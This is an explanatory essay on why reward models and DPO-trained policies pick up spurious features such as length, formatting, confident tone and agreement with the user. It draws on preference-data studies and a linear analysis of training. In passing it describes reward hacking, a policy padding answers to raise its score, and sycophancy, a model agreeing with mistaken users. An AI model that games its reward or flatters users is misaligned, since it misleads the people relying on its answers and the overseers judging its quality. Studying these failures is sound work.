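# How reward models come to rely on simple spurious features

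## What a reward model learns and what makes a feature spurious

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives each output of an AI system a single score as a proxy for human preference. Developers train it on comparisons between outputs, then use its scores to train or steer another model, typically a chatbot. This approach became popular because most people can say which of two answers they prefer, even though nobody can write a formula for a good answer. However, the scores can reflect features other than quality. Reward models often give higher scores to responses that are longer, have more formatting, agree with the user or contain particular words, and a chatbot trained on these scores tends to produce more responses with those features.

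### From comparisons to a score

Collecting preference data starts with a prompt and two responses to it, usually sampled from the model that the developers want to improve or a closely related one. A human annotator, or a second language model acting as judge, picks the better response. The result is a preference pair, with one response marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes interfaces where annotators place their preference on a scale of five or eight steps, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and keep only which response was preferred. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, the developers took the chosen responses from a large model and the rejected ones from a much smaller model of the same family.

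As Lambert points out, a response labeled "chosen" only has to be preferred to the alternative it was shown with. Both responses may be wrong, and the pair still goes into the training set.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with one small layer added on top, which turns the network's internal state at the end of a response into a number, r. To connect these numbers to the annotators' choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

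P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give each response a 50% probability of being chosen. A gap of 1 point gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 73%, and a gap of 2 points gives it 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). A pair with a 2-point gap has a loss of about 0.13 if the model ranks it correctly and about 2.13 if it ranks it wrongly.

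The formula uses only the gap between the two scores. Adding 100 to every score, or a different constant for each prompt, leaves all the predicted preferences the same. A raw score of 7 therefore means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and the downstream behaviour it leads to.

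Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features such as correctness, length and politeness. Each feature then affects the loss only through its feature difference, which is its value in the chosen response minus its value in the rejected one. If the two responses are equally long, the pair gives no information about how much weight length should get. But if the chosen response is 200 words longer, training on the pair pushes the weight on length up, whatever the annotator's reason for choosing it.

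### How developers use the score

The system that produces the outputs is called the policy. In reinforcement learning, developers sample responses from the policy, score them with the reward model and adjust the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The whole process, from comparisons to policy, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers almost always subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a coefficient β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from the starting model's. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The optimal policy under this objective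 gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward. A 1-point advantage in reward therefore multiplies the odds of one response against another by 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1, so a small error in the reward can have a very large effect on the policy when the penalty is weak.

Best-of-N selection draws N responses to a prompt, scores them with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy's parameters. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) cites a proof that this procedure asymptotically optimises the same penalised objective as reinforcement learning, so a larger N has roughly the same effect as a smaller β. Earlier theoretical work found best-of-N vulnerable to reward hacking, where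 a system earns a high score by exploiting faults in the reward model. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that with N properly tuned, and under mild conditions on the two models, the method is optimal for the win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that its outputs win. But if the judges of those comparisons also favour length, the method can achieve a high win rate even when the reward model wrongly rewards length.

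Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not use a separate reward model. They rearranged the formula for the best policy to express the reward as β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt and so cancels when two responses are compared. Here π(y) is the probability of response y under the policy, and π_ref(y) is its probability under the starting model. DPO substitutes this expression for r in the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. The reward is then implicit in the policy, so there is no separate scorer to inspect. If the implicit reward rises with length, the policy has by definition shifted probability towards longer responses.

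### Intended and spurious features

An intended feature is a property that the designers want the reward to depend on, such as correctness. A spurious feature is a property that correlates with the preference labels in the training data but should not decide the reward. This definition depends on a judgment about what should decide the reward. Statisticians avoid that judgment by calling a correlation spurious when it isn't causal, because it arose by chance or because a third factor drives both variables. Machine-learning researchers rarely use the word in this sense. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed 287 papers and found a causal definition in only 12. In 126 papers, a correlation was spurious because it fails to generalise to new data, in 104 because it is irrelevant to the task, in 80 because it does harm, and in 53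 because a human would not use it. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness mostly reflects what the developer or user intended and is seldom a property of the data.

For reward models, the causal definition would give the wrong answer in an important case. Suppose annotators pick longer answers because they are longer. Length then causes the label, so the definition would not count it as spurious. The human-likeness standard fails in the same way, since a reward model that favours length would be copying its annotators faithfully. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical study of DPO, takes the designer's side. It calls a feature spurious if, by design, the feature should not determine what the policy does, and it allows that such a feature may well influence annotators. Its formal assumption, that human preferences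 stay the same when the spurious features change and the causal ones do not, is harder to reconcile with this and with its own example, in which annotators prefer longer responses at equal quality. The assumption works if "preferences" refers to what a response is really worth to people, but it doesn't describe the choices that annotators record.

Calling a feature spurious therefore requires stating what the designers intend to reward, which may vary with the prompt. Brevity is part of the quality when a user asks for a one-sentence summary. If the user asks for a full tutorial, a longer answer may be better because it covers more, and the designers want to reward that coverage. The natural test is to compare a counterfactual pair, two responses that differ as far as possible in only one feature, such as an answer and the same answer with padding. The two may still differ in other ways,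 because it is hard to add 200 words to an answer without adding any content.

A shortcut is a spurious feature that a trained model relies on. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) notes that much of the literature treats the two terms as synonyms. The distinction is useful because length, for example, can be spurious in a dataset, given what the designers want, even if a particular reward model trained on that dataset doesn't use it.

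Hermann and colleagues also use two terms to explain which features become shortcuts. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the training label. For preference pairs, one can read it as the share of pairs in which the feature points to the chosen response, so 50% means the feature gives no information. Availability is how easily a model can extract and use the feature, regardless of how predictive it is. Response length is highly available. Whether a proof contains a mistake in its fourth step is much less available, though it may predict a careful annotator's choice far better.

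The researchers needed the second term because predictivity alone could not explain what they and others had seen, such as image classifiers that rely on an animal's texture when its shape is equally predictive. When two features are correlated, even a statistically ideal classifier gives some weight to both, so some reliance on the shortcut is not evidence of bias. Hermann and colleagues therefore subtract the ideal classifier's reliance from the trained model's and call the difference the shortcut bias. Feature priority is the broader name for the tendency to learn some features earlier, or to rely on them more, than their predictivity warrants. It comes largely from the way gradient descent fits a network.

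### A reward with a length term

Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for a correct answer and 1 point for every hundred words, so being correct adds as much to the score as 200 extra words. A correct answer of 200 words then scores 4, and a wrong answer of 500 words scores 5. With that 1-point lead, the model predicts a 73% chance that people prefer the wrong answer.

Such a model can still do very well on a standard test. Suppose that every held-out pair contains one correct and one wrong answer, and that annotators always chose the correct one. Suppose also that correct answers are on average 100 words longer, and that the difference in length follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 150 words. The model then makes a mistake only when the wrong answer is more than 200 words longer, which happens in about 2% of pairs, so its accuracy is 98%. A model that ignored correctness and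 only counted words would reach 75% on the same pairs. If a tenth of the labels were random errors, the faulty model would score 88% and a perfect one 90%, and few developers would investigate such a small difference.

If the wrong answers are instead 300 words longer on average than the correct ones, with the same spread, the same formula's accuracy drops to 25%, well below chance. Hermann and colleagues describe this pattern for shortcuts in general: good results on test data from the same source as the training data, and poor results on other data. Optimising a policy against the reward makes a shift to other data quite likely, because a policy that cannot solve a problem can still write 200 more words, which raises this reward as much as solving the problem would.

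### Learned early, still relied on, and visible in the policy

A reward model may learn a spurious feature early in training, the finished model may still rely on it, and that reliance may change what the policy does. Discussions of spurious features easily conflate these three claims, but each needs separate evidence because any of them can be true without the others.

Early learning is the easiest to derive. Moya and colleagues show that, for DPO with a simple log-linear policy, all preference pairs count about equally in the first update. That update therefore changes the weight on a spurious feature in proportion to the feature's average difference between chosen and rejected responses. If chosen responses are longer on average, the weight on length increases immediately. Moya and colleagues note that this does not determine the final weight, because later updates could bring it back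 to zero, so they need a separate argument about the end of training. An experimenter who wants to show early learning has to test the model at several points during training, since a model can also learn a feature late and keep it.

Whether the finished model relies on the feature depends on how its scores respond when the feature changes, which we can test with counterfactual pairs. Held-out accuracy isn't enough to determine this, as the 98% above shows. Neither is a correlation between score and length, because the correct answers in that example are longer, so even a perfect reward model would give longer answers higher scores on average.

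The effect on the policy depends on more than the reward model. In best-of-N selection, a reward for length can't affect the choice if all N candidates are equally long. In reinforcement learning, a strong KL penalty may keep the policy close to its starting point. Even when the policy does change, Moya and colleagues find that harm depends on how the feature's relation to quality shifts between training and deployment. Nor does a change in the policy show that it learned a shortcut, since responses may get longer during training because longer responses are more complete. Attributing the change to a shortcut would require comparing the policy with another trained in the same way on a reward without the length term. Reliance and behaviour are most closely linked in DPO, where the implicit reward is computed from the policy's own probabilities. Even there, a preference for length measured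 on stored pairs of responses may look different in the text the policy generates.

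## How spurious features enter preference data

A feature can correlate with preference labels for three reasons. Raters may respond to the feature itself, for example by trusting an answer because it sounds confident. The feature may accompany real quality, as when longer answers win because they cover more. Or the way developers built the dataset may link the feature to the label, even if no rater cared about it. More than one of these reasons can apply to the same feature. Because a preference pair records only which response won, researchers have to infer the cause from other evidence.

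### Raters who respond to the cue

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied which features predict human choices. They used 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two chatbot responses. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more authoritative or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression, equivalent to the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum of these features as the reward. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about the same as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

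With the other features held equal, no feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone was a stronger one in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

Sharma and colleagues used 266 misconceptions to test more directly whether raters choose a response because it agrees with the user. A regression on existing data can't show this, because users are often right, and then the response that agrees is also the correct one. Crowdworkers chose between a response that corrected the misconception, with an explanation, and one that agreed with it, which the researchers had picked from 4,096 samples for its high reward-model score. They usually preferred the correction, but less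 reliably for harder misconceptions. The crowdworkers were judging replies to someone else's mistaken belief and had no internet access, so their mistakes probably reflect how convincing the text was more than any pleasure in being agreed with.

An assertive tone helps make text convincing. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied tone by giving language models a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative or cautious when writing news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers checked a subset more carefully. The table gives the share of answers marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

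| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found about twice the error rate in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones, yet crowdworkers reported less than a third as many errors in the assertive answers. The researchers' figures are rough, since they checked 300 answers spread over five instructions. The cautious answers were also shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. But neither problem explains why crowdworkers reported fewer errors in the assertive answers when the researchers found more.

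Hosking and colleagues also found that a general impression of an answer affected judgments of its accuracy. Crowdworkers who were shown an answer to a different question marked it as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request. Overall quality scores from a separate group of raters had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness. This correlation doesn't establish whether an assertive tone raised the scores or whether good answers come across as more assertive.

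Formatting is easier to study because a program can count it. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) counted it in the answers from about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. Lists appeared in 38.8% of winning answers and 31.7% of losing ones, and bold text appeared in 7.6% of winners and 4.5% of losers. Winning answers were also longer, averaging 192 words against 160. The pattern was stronger in GPT-4's choices on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses it as the judge, where bold text appeared in 42.8% of winners and 16.8% of losers. Many preference datasets use GPT-4's judgments as labels, so its preferences enter the data too.

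Better chatbots may also use more formatting, so Zhang and colleagues built counterfactual pairs, 200 for each format, by removing the format from responses that contained it. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text in 89.5% of pairs, the version with emojis in 86.75% and the version with a list in 75.75% (50% would mean no preference). One reward model, FsfairX, preferred bold text in 95.5% of pairs but emojis in only 15%. Its training data likewise had more bold text in the chosen responses and more emojis in the rejected ones. By contrast, Zephyr, a DPO model, preferred exclamation marks in 72% of pairs, though they were slightly less common in the chosen responses it was trained on than in the rejected ones. Human raters did not take this test, so the evidence about them is limited to the counts.

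### Cues that accompany quality

More recent work suggests that responses that agree with the user are often preferred because the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) re-examines HH-RLHF, along with Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. A language model graded how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The share of pairs in which the chosen response agreed more exceeded the share in which it agreed less by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties were the most common result in all three.

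In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement was 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim and 3.4 points when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal one. Among Chatbot Arena voters, it was 14.2 and 23.4 points, respectively. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred the response that agreed less (a difference of −2.3 points). Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the instructions may matter, since Arena voters may simply pick the answer they like, while Community Alignment annotators may think more about values.

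These results make it harder to claim that raters generally reward flattery, but they don't refute Sharma and colleagues, who estimated the effect of agreement with other features held fixed, whereas the newer figures are raw differences. However, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues note, raters may have good reasons to prefer agreement when a dataset is full of valid claims, and a model trained on their preferences may still learn to associate agreement with reward. It may then give high scores to responses that agree with a mistaken user, even if the raters were right every time.

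Length can track quality even more closely. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared generated outputs of deliberately different quality, and the better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs given to human annotators. Always choosing the longer output would have ranked nearly every pair correctly, while the annotators preferred the better output 66.9% of the time. A reward model trained on the intended rankings would need to learn almost nothing except length to reproduce them.

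### Cues created by the construction of the dataset

Some preference pairs are created without raters comparing two answers. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied three datasets for reward models that judge answers to questions about images. They trained two reward models on each dataset, one with the images and one with only the text, all from the same 8-billion-parameter vision-language model. They then measured each model's accuracy on held-out pairs from the dataset it was trained on.

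| Dataset | Source of the labels | Chosen response is longer | With images | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | False details inserted into good answers to make the rejected ones | 31.5% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| VLFeedback | Ratings by GPT-4V, a model that can process images | 59.8% | 87.1% | 85.4% |
| RLHF-V | Human corrections of a model's errors | 67.8% | 87.0% | 85.5% |

The text alone was therefore almost enough to identify the chosen response. In POVID, the inserted details often had nothing to do with the question, so a model could learn to penalise irrelevant description without checking the image. When Li and colleagues removed the images at test time, the accuracy of models trained with images fell by only 2.8 points on average, which suggests that even these models relied mostly on the text. Length explained only a small part of the text-only models' accuracy, which fell little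 when the researchers balanced the test pairs by length.

A careful reader can sometimes tell from the wording alone that an answer is wrong, so high text-only accuracy doesn't prove that the clues are spurious. But legitimate clues should also work on other data, and these mostly didn't. When Li and colleagues tested each image-and-text model on the other two datasets, average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 68.1%. The model trained on POVID scored 47.8% on RLHF-V, slightly worse than guessing. Dataset size doesn't explain the drop, because a model trained on only 3,000 VLFeedback instructions averaged 78.8% on the other datasets, while the POVID model, trained on over 16,000, averaged 53.9%.

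The datasets may also differ in what they count as a better answer, which would lower accuracy even if the models used no shortcut. To connect the drop to text clues, Li and colleagues divided the unfamiliar pairs by whether the text-only model ranked them correctly. The full models were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong. Part of this gap is expected, because two models with the same starting weights and training pairs tend to make the same mistakes. A gap this large still suggests that the text clues strongly influenced the full models.

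Any systematic difference in how developers produce the two responses, such as the difference in model size in the Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 data, can have the same effect. Very few such pairs may be enough. Zhang and colleagues started with about 71,600 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by GPT-4, and removed every example with the format they were studying. They then added a small number of pairs that differed only in that format, always marking the formatted version as chosen. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model on the mixture for one pass and measured how often it preferred the formatted version in their counterfactual pairs.

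| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The 0.70% in the last row is at most about 500 pairs. So few were enough partly because format is the only feature that differs within an added pair, so training on the pair can only increase the weight on format. The cleaned data also contained no examples in which the formatted answer lost, whereas an ordinary dataset would contain many. The experiment therefore shows that a small number of biased pairs is enough when no other examples contradict them, but a similar number could have a weaker effect in an ordinary dataset.

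### The dispute over whether length is spurious

Longer answers often contain more information, so a preference for them may be reasonable. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides the reasons a response wins into desirability (qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness) and information mass (the amount of information in the response). On this view, length affects preferences mainly through information mass. In Hosking and colleagues' data, quality scores rose with length only until repetition became a problem, which fits this view.

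Another argument that the preference for length is legitimate comes from attempts to remove it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that Bu and colleagues found that two such methods more than doubled a reward model's failures on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. This is weak evidence because the comparison uses the annotators' choices as the standard of quality, and the dispute is about whether those choices track quality.

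Studies that measure quality separately provide the most useful evidence for the opposite view. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared preferences between answers to clinical cases with scores on a rubric for safety-critical qualities. The preferred answers were systematically longer and tended to score lower on the rubric. But safety is only part of what makes a medical answer good, so the longer answers may have been better in other respects. *compar:IA* (2026) describes the same difficulty on a chatbot comparison site run by the French government. Answers that are longer, sound more confident or contain more emojis may win there even when the information is equally good, and the site's developers find this hard to separate from genuine preference.

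*JudgmentBench* tried to separate length from quality by reversing the length difference. It regenerated the worse output to be longer than the better one, then asked the original annotators to judge the pair again. The paper acknowledges that this result can't isolate a bias towards length, because the new output may contain more useful analysis and regenerating it may have changed its quality in other ways.

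A more decisive experiment would have raters compare a short answer with a padded version and with an equally long version that adds relevant information. Raters who favour the padded version are responding to length, but if they favour only the informative version, length was standing in for content. Maths problems suit this experiment because a solution can be expanded without changing whether it is correct. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses such problems, with verbose correct answers that average 477 words, to test whether verbosity alone can make a reward model prefer a wrong answer. Giving similar pairs to human raters would show whether a preference for verbosity was already in the data.

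Varying how well raters can check the answers would also help. If the preference for length shrinks when experts with enough time judge the same pairs, the original raters were probably using length as a substitute for checking. Hosking and colleagues' comparison of crowdworkers with more careful annotators provides this kind of evidence for assertiveness.

Even if longer answers do contain more information, the more informative answer isn't always better. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested models that judge answers about images. Their accuracy was above 65% when the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, but only slightly above chance when it was the wrong choice in half of them.

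Zhang and colleagues point out that even when people genuinely like a format, rewarding it can cause problems in training, because a policy can change its formatting more easily than it can improve its content.

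## Why the training loss gives spurious features weight

Preference data usually contain intended features, such as correctness, as well as spurious ones, such as length. A model could in principle learn to use only the intended features, but whether it does depends on how the loss divides weight between features that occur together. Moya and colleagues worked this out for a simple form of DPO. In their main theorem, they proved that a spurious feature almost always ends up with some weight, however much data the developers collect. The derivation is correct, but the theorem's one exception matters more than the paper suggests, because raters who ignore the spurious feature can produce it.

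### Logistic regression on feature differences

The analysis assumes a log-linear policy, in which the probability of a response is proportional to e raised to a weighted sum of its features. Let θ be the change in these weights since the start of training, and Δ the list of feature differences for one preference pair. The implicit reward of the chosen response then exceeds that of the rejected one by β θ·Δ, and the loss on the pair is −log sigmoid(β θ·Δ).

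This is logistic regression with feature differences as inputs. With β set to 1 and weights starting at zero, it is also the Bradley-Terry loss for a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features, so Moya and colleagues can apply their results to reward models. The match is exact for a reward model that keeps its language model frozen and trains only the final layer, but its features are the network's internal values, which may not separate neatly into intended and spurious ones.

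Most of what follows depends on two summaries of the data. The mean difference μ contains, for each feature, the average difference between the chosen and rejected responses. The second-moment matrix Σ contains the average product of every two feature differences. Its diagonal entries measure how much responses differ in each feature, and its other entries (the cross moments) measure how much the differences in two features vary together. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses reverses the sign of every difference but leaves the products unchanged, so Σ depends only on which responses the developers paired, while μ also depends on which ones the raters chose.

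### From the first update to the equilibrium

The gradient of the loss on one pair is −β(1 − sigmoid(β θ·Δ))Δ. The factor in brackets is the probability the model assigns to the wrong outcome, so pairs it already ranks correctly with high confidence have little influence. At the start, θ is zero and this factor is ½ for every pair, so the average gradient is −(β/2)μ and the first update is proportional to μ, as described earlier. This update does not correct for overlap between features. If length and completeness have the same mean difference, their weights rise equally, even if chosen responses are longer only because they are more complete.

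Later updates correct for overlap. While the score differences are small, the factor is close to ½ − (β/4)θ·Δ, and the average gradient becomes

−(β/2)μ + (β²/4)Σθ

The second term grows with the weights and pushes against the first. They balance when

Σθ = (2/β)μ

The same equation solves a simpler least-squares problem, which is to choose θ so that θ·Δ is as close as possible to the constant 2/β across all pairs. A spurious feature keeps some weight if adding it to the intended features improves this fit.

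Moya and colleagues identify two channels for this. Mean spurious bias is a nonzero average difference in the spurious feature, which gives the feature weight even if it varies independently of everything else. Correlation leakage comes from a nonzero cross moment between a spurious and an intended feature, and it can give the spurious feature weight even when its mean difference is zero. Under the theorem, if either channel is present, the spurious weight is nonzero unless the two contributions cancel exactly. The number of pairs doesn't appear in the equation, and more data from the same source improve the estimates of μ and Σ without changing their true values.

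### A two-feature example

Take one intended feature and one spurious feature, with β = 1. Both second moments are 1 and the cross moment is 0.4. The chosen response leads by 0.05 on average in the intended feature and by 0.03 in the spurious one. These leads are small compared with the typical difference of about 1, so the raters' choices are noisy and the scores stay small. The equilibrium conditions are

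θ_intended + 0.4 θ_spurious = 0.10

0.4 θ_intended + θ_spurious = 0.06

Subtracting 0.4 times the first equation from the second leaves 0.84 θ_spurious = 0.02. The spurious weight is about 0.024 and the intended weight about 0.090. A response that is 1 unit worse in the intended feature still scores higher if it has more than 3.8 extra units of the spurious one.

Changing only the spurious mean gives quite different results.

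| Mean spurious difference | Intended weight | Spurious weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.090 | 0.024 |
| 0.02 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.119 | −0.048 |

In the last row, chosen and rejected responses have the same amount of the spurious feature on average, yet the model gives it a negative weight. The intended feature is a noisy guide to the winner. The spurious feature shares some of its variation but doesn't itself indicate the winner, so subtracting it removes part of the noise. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Leakage can therefore give length either a negative or a positive weight. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) measures reliance by averaging the square of the spurious features' contribution to the score difference (leaving out the factor β), so a negative weight counts as much as a positive one.

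The spurious weight is zero only when the mean spurious difference is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. This is how much higher the chosen responses would score on the spurious feature, on average, if its link with the intended feature were the only cause. The weight is positive when the difference is larger than 0.02 and negative when it is smaller.

Even in this case, the model uses the spurious feature for a while. The first update raises the feature's weight because the feature's mean is positive. If the updates are very small, the weight climbs to about 0.015 and then returns to zero. At that peak, the intended feature's weight is 0.062, and it eventually reaches 0.100. A developer who stops training at the peak gets a model with a shortcut that further training on the same data would have removed.

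### Raters who ignore the spurious feature

Moya and colleagues set the exact cancellation aside because almost any change in the numbers destroys it, but it can arise naturally when raters look only at the intended feature. For example, two responses 1 unit apart in that feature might differ on average by 0.4 units in the spurious one. If the chosen responses lead by 0.05 in the intended feature, they will then lead by 0.02 in the spurious one, which is exactly the value that gives the spurious feature no weight. The same holds with many features, provided the raters' choices depend only on the intended ones and the average spurious difference is a linear function of the intended differences. If their choices also follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, the linearity is unnecessary, and the full loss has its minimum at a spurious weight of zero.

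This is a problem for a stronger claim by Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*. They argue that DPO and RLHF make an AI system care about every feature that correlates with true value in training, even with unlimited data and labels that never point the wrong way. If all the feature differences follow a joint normal distribution, their conditions can hold while the equation above gives the spurious features no weight.

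One of the simulations by Moya and colleagues falls under this exception. They drew correlated features from a bell curve and generated choices by the Bradley-Terry formula from the intended features alone. During training, the spurious weights rose above the predicted value and then fell, but they were still above it after 15,000 steps. Moya and colleagues attribute the gap to score differences that had grown too large for the approximation to hold. Alternatively, the weights may still have been falling toward zero when training stopped.

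With such raters, a lasting spurious weight must have another cause, most likely that the model measures the intended feature imperfectly. Suppose that half of the variation in the model's measurement of the intended feature is noise that the raters don't see, and that μ and Σ are otherwise as in the example. The spurious feature is then more closely tied to what the raters judge than to the model's noisy version of it. Its mean difference is 0.04, but the model's own features explain only 0.02, and its weight settles at about 0.048. For example, if a reward model can count words but often misses errors in a proof, length gives it real information about which proof the raters preferred, even though the raters never considered length.

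If raters do respond to the spurious feature, the model can simply learn the weight they give it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, weights of 0.090 and 0.024 in the raters' own judgments would produce the means in the original example, and the model would recover those weights. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, described an extreme version in which raters label responses by whether they look good at a quick glance. Looking good has a correlation of 0.8 with being good, and the model puts nearly all its weight on looking good. In the linear case, the equation also gives this result, with no weight at all on being good. The people who wrote the post accepted the description.

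### When a shift does harm

Moya and colleagues study what happens when new pairs differ from the training data. They compare the trained weights with the best possible weights for the deployment data, scoring each by the average log-probability it gives to the preferred responses in that data. They split the trained weights' shortfall into two parts. The estimation part arises because the training data has a finite number of pairs, n, and its bound shrinks mainly in proportion to 1/√n. The shift part would remain even with unlimited training data, so collecting more of the same data cannot reduce it.

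If the intended features keep the same means, the objective changes by approximately (β/2) θ_spurious · (new spurious mean − old spurious mean). In the original example, the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses is 0.0052 on the training data. If the spurious feature's lead drops from 0.03 to 0, the gap falls by 14%; if the lead reverses to −0.03, the gap falls by 27%; and if the lead doubles to 0.06, the gap rises by 14%. These effects change sign when the spurious weight is negative, so a model that penalises length does worse when better answers become longer. With several spurious features, a shift can leave the average gap unchanged because gains from some features offset losses from others.

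When a spurious feature no longer favors the winner on average, it still adds noise to the ranking, which the average gap doesn't measure. Individual responses still differ in the feature, and the model still adds points for those differences, even though they no longer help predict the winner. For example, a reward model trained on long correct solutions may underrate a short correct one even where length and correctness are unrelated.

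The definition of deployment error also depends on who judges the deployment pairs. If users favour length as much as the training raters did, the best deployment weights include a reward for length, and that reward need not count as an error. The theorem concerns changes between two sets of comparisons, so it doesn't cover a bias that both sets share.

### Checks from linear models to Llama

The equilibrium formula predicts well when its assumptions hold. Moya and colleagues sampled 10,000 sets of feature differences with five intended and five spurious features, without simulating raters, and trained a linear model 30 times. The largest score difference in a monitored subsample stayed below 1 throughout, and the final overall size of the spurious weights was within sampling error of the formula's prediction.

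In another linear simulation, the researchers varied the training set from 200 to 50,000 pairs and tested on both ordinary pairs and pairs with the spurious features' signs reversed. With more data, accuracy rose slightly on the ordinary pairs but levelled off just below 50% on the reversed pairs. This matches the predicted split between estimation and shift. The source of the spurious weight is less clear, because the paper lists a label rule that uses only the intended features, and an unrestricted fit to such labels would end with no spurious weight. The spurious weight must come from either the cap that the researchers placed on the size of the weights or some other link between the spurious features and the labels.

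For a nonlinear test, they scrambled all the features together with a fixed random network and trained a small neural network on the resulting pairs. It was about 70 percentage points more accurate when the spurious features agreed with quality than when they conflicted with it. With the correlation reversed, its accuracy was about 25%, well below chance, and stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. A likely reason is that the main shortcut was a better measure of quality than the intended features, so even an ideal learner would have relied on it heavily. In the listed settings, the shortcut had noise of 0.15 and a coefficient of 6 on the underlying quality, while the intended features had noise of 1.0.

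In the language-model test, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, read descriptions of two invented hotels and chose one for a guest. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined the correct choice. The descriptions also gave details such as the street number, the size of the lobby and the number of employees, which had a correlation of 0.99 with the hotel's true value in training. The researchers trained the model with DPO for one pass over 5,000 pairs and tested it on 2,000 pairs of each kind.

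| Spurious details in the test pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correlated with value, as in training | 92.25% |
| Unrelated to value | 74.00% |
| Correlation reversed | 64.20% |

The middle figure is slightly uncertain, because the paper also reports 74.5% and 77.8% for the two hotel positions separately, and these can't average to 74.0%, but the drop is large in any case. The drop also shows the noise effect, since the spurious details in the middle row favour neither hotel on average. Llama still did better than chance when the correlation was reversed, so it must have learned something about the intended attributes. The small network, by contrast, followed the shortcut most of the time. Moya and colleagues did not vary the number of ordinary preference pairs for Llama, so the evidence that more data doesn't help comes from the simpler models.

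A correlation of 0.99 is far stronger than the link between formatting and votes on Chatbot Arena. The hotel result shows that a language model can learn this kind of reliance through DPO, but it gives little idea of how much reliance ordinary data would produce.

### Larger scores and changing features

The equilibrium equation replaces the sigmoid with a straight line, ½ + z/4, where z is the score difference. The error is less than 0.02 for differences of up to 1 point, but it grows to just under 0.12 at 2 points, where the sigmoid gives a probability of 88% and the line gives 100%. The equation's results are therefore unreliable for a reward model that often produces score differences this large.

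The straight-line approximation makes the predicted weights too small, because the real loss flattens out as scores grow and so limits the weights less. Moya and colleagues correct this by multiplying the predicted weights by 0.25 divided by the average of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the observed choice. If the scores in every pair differed by 2 points, the factor would be about 2.4. In simulations where raters used both kinds of feature, the corrected formula recovered the size of the spurious weights, while the uncorrected one underestimated it. The correction leaves the ratios between weights unchanged, which is also an approximation.

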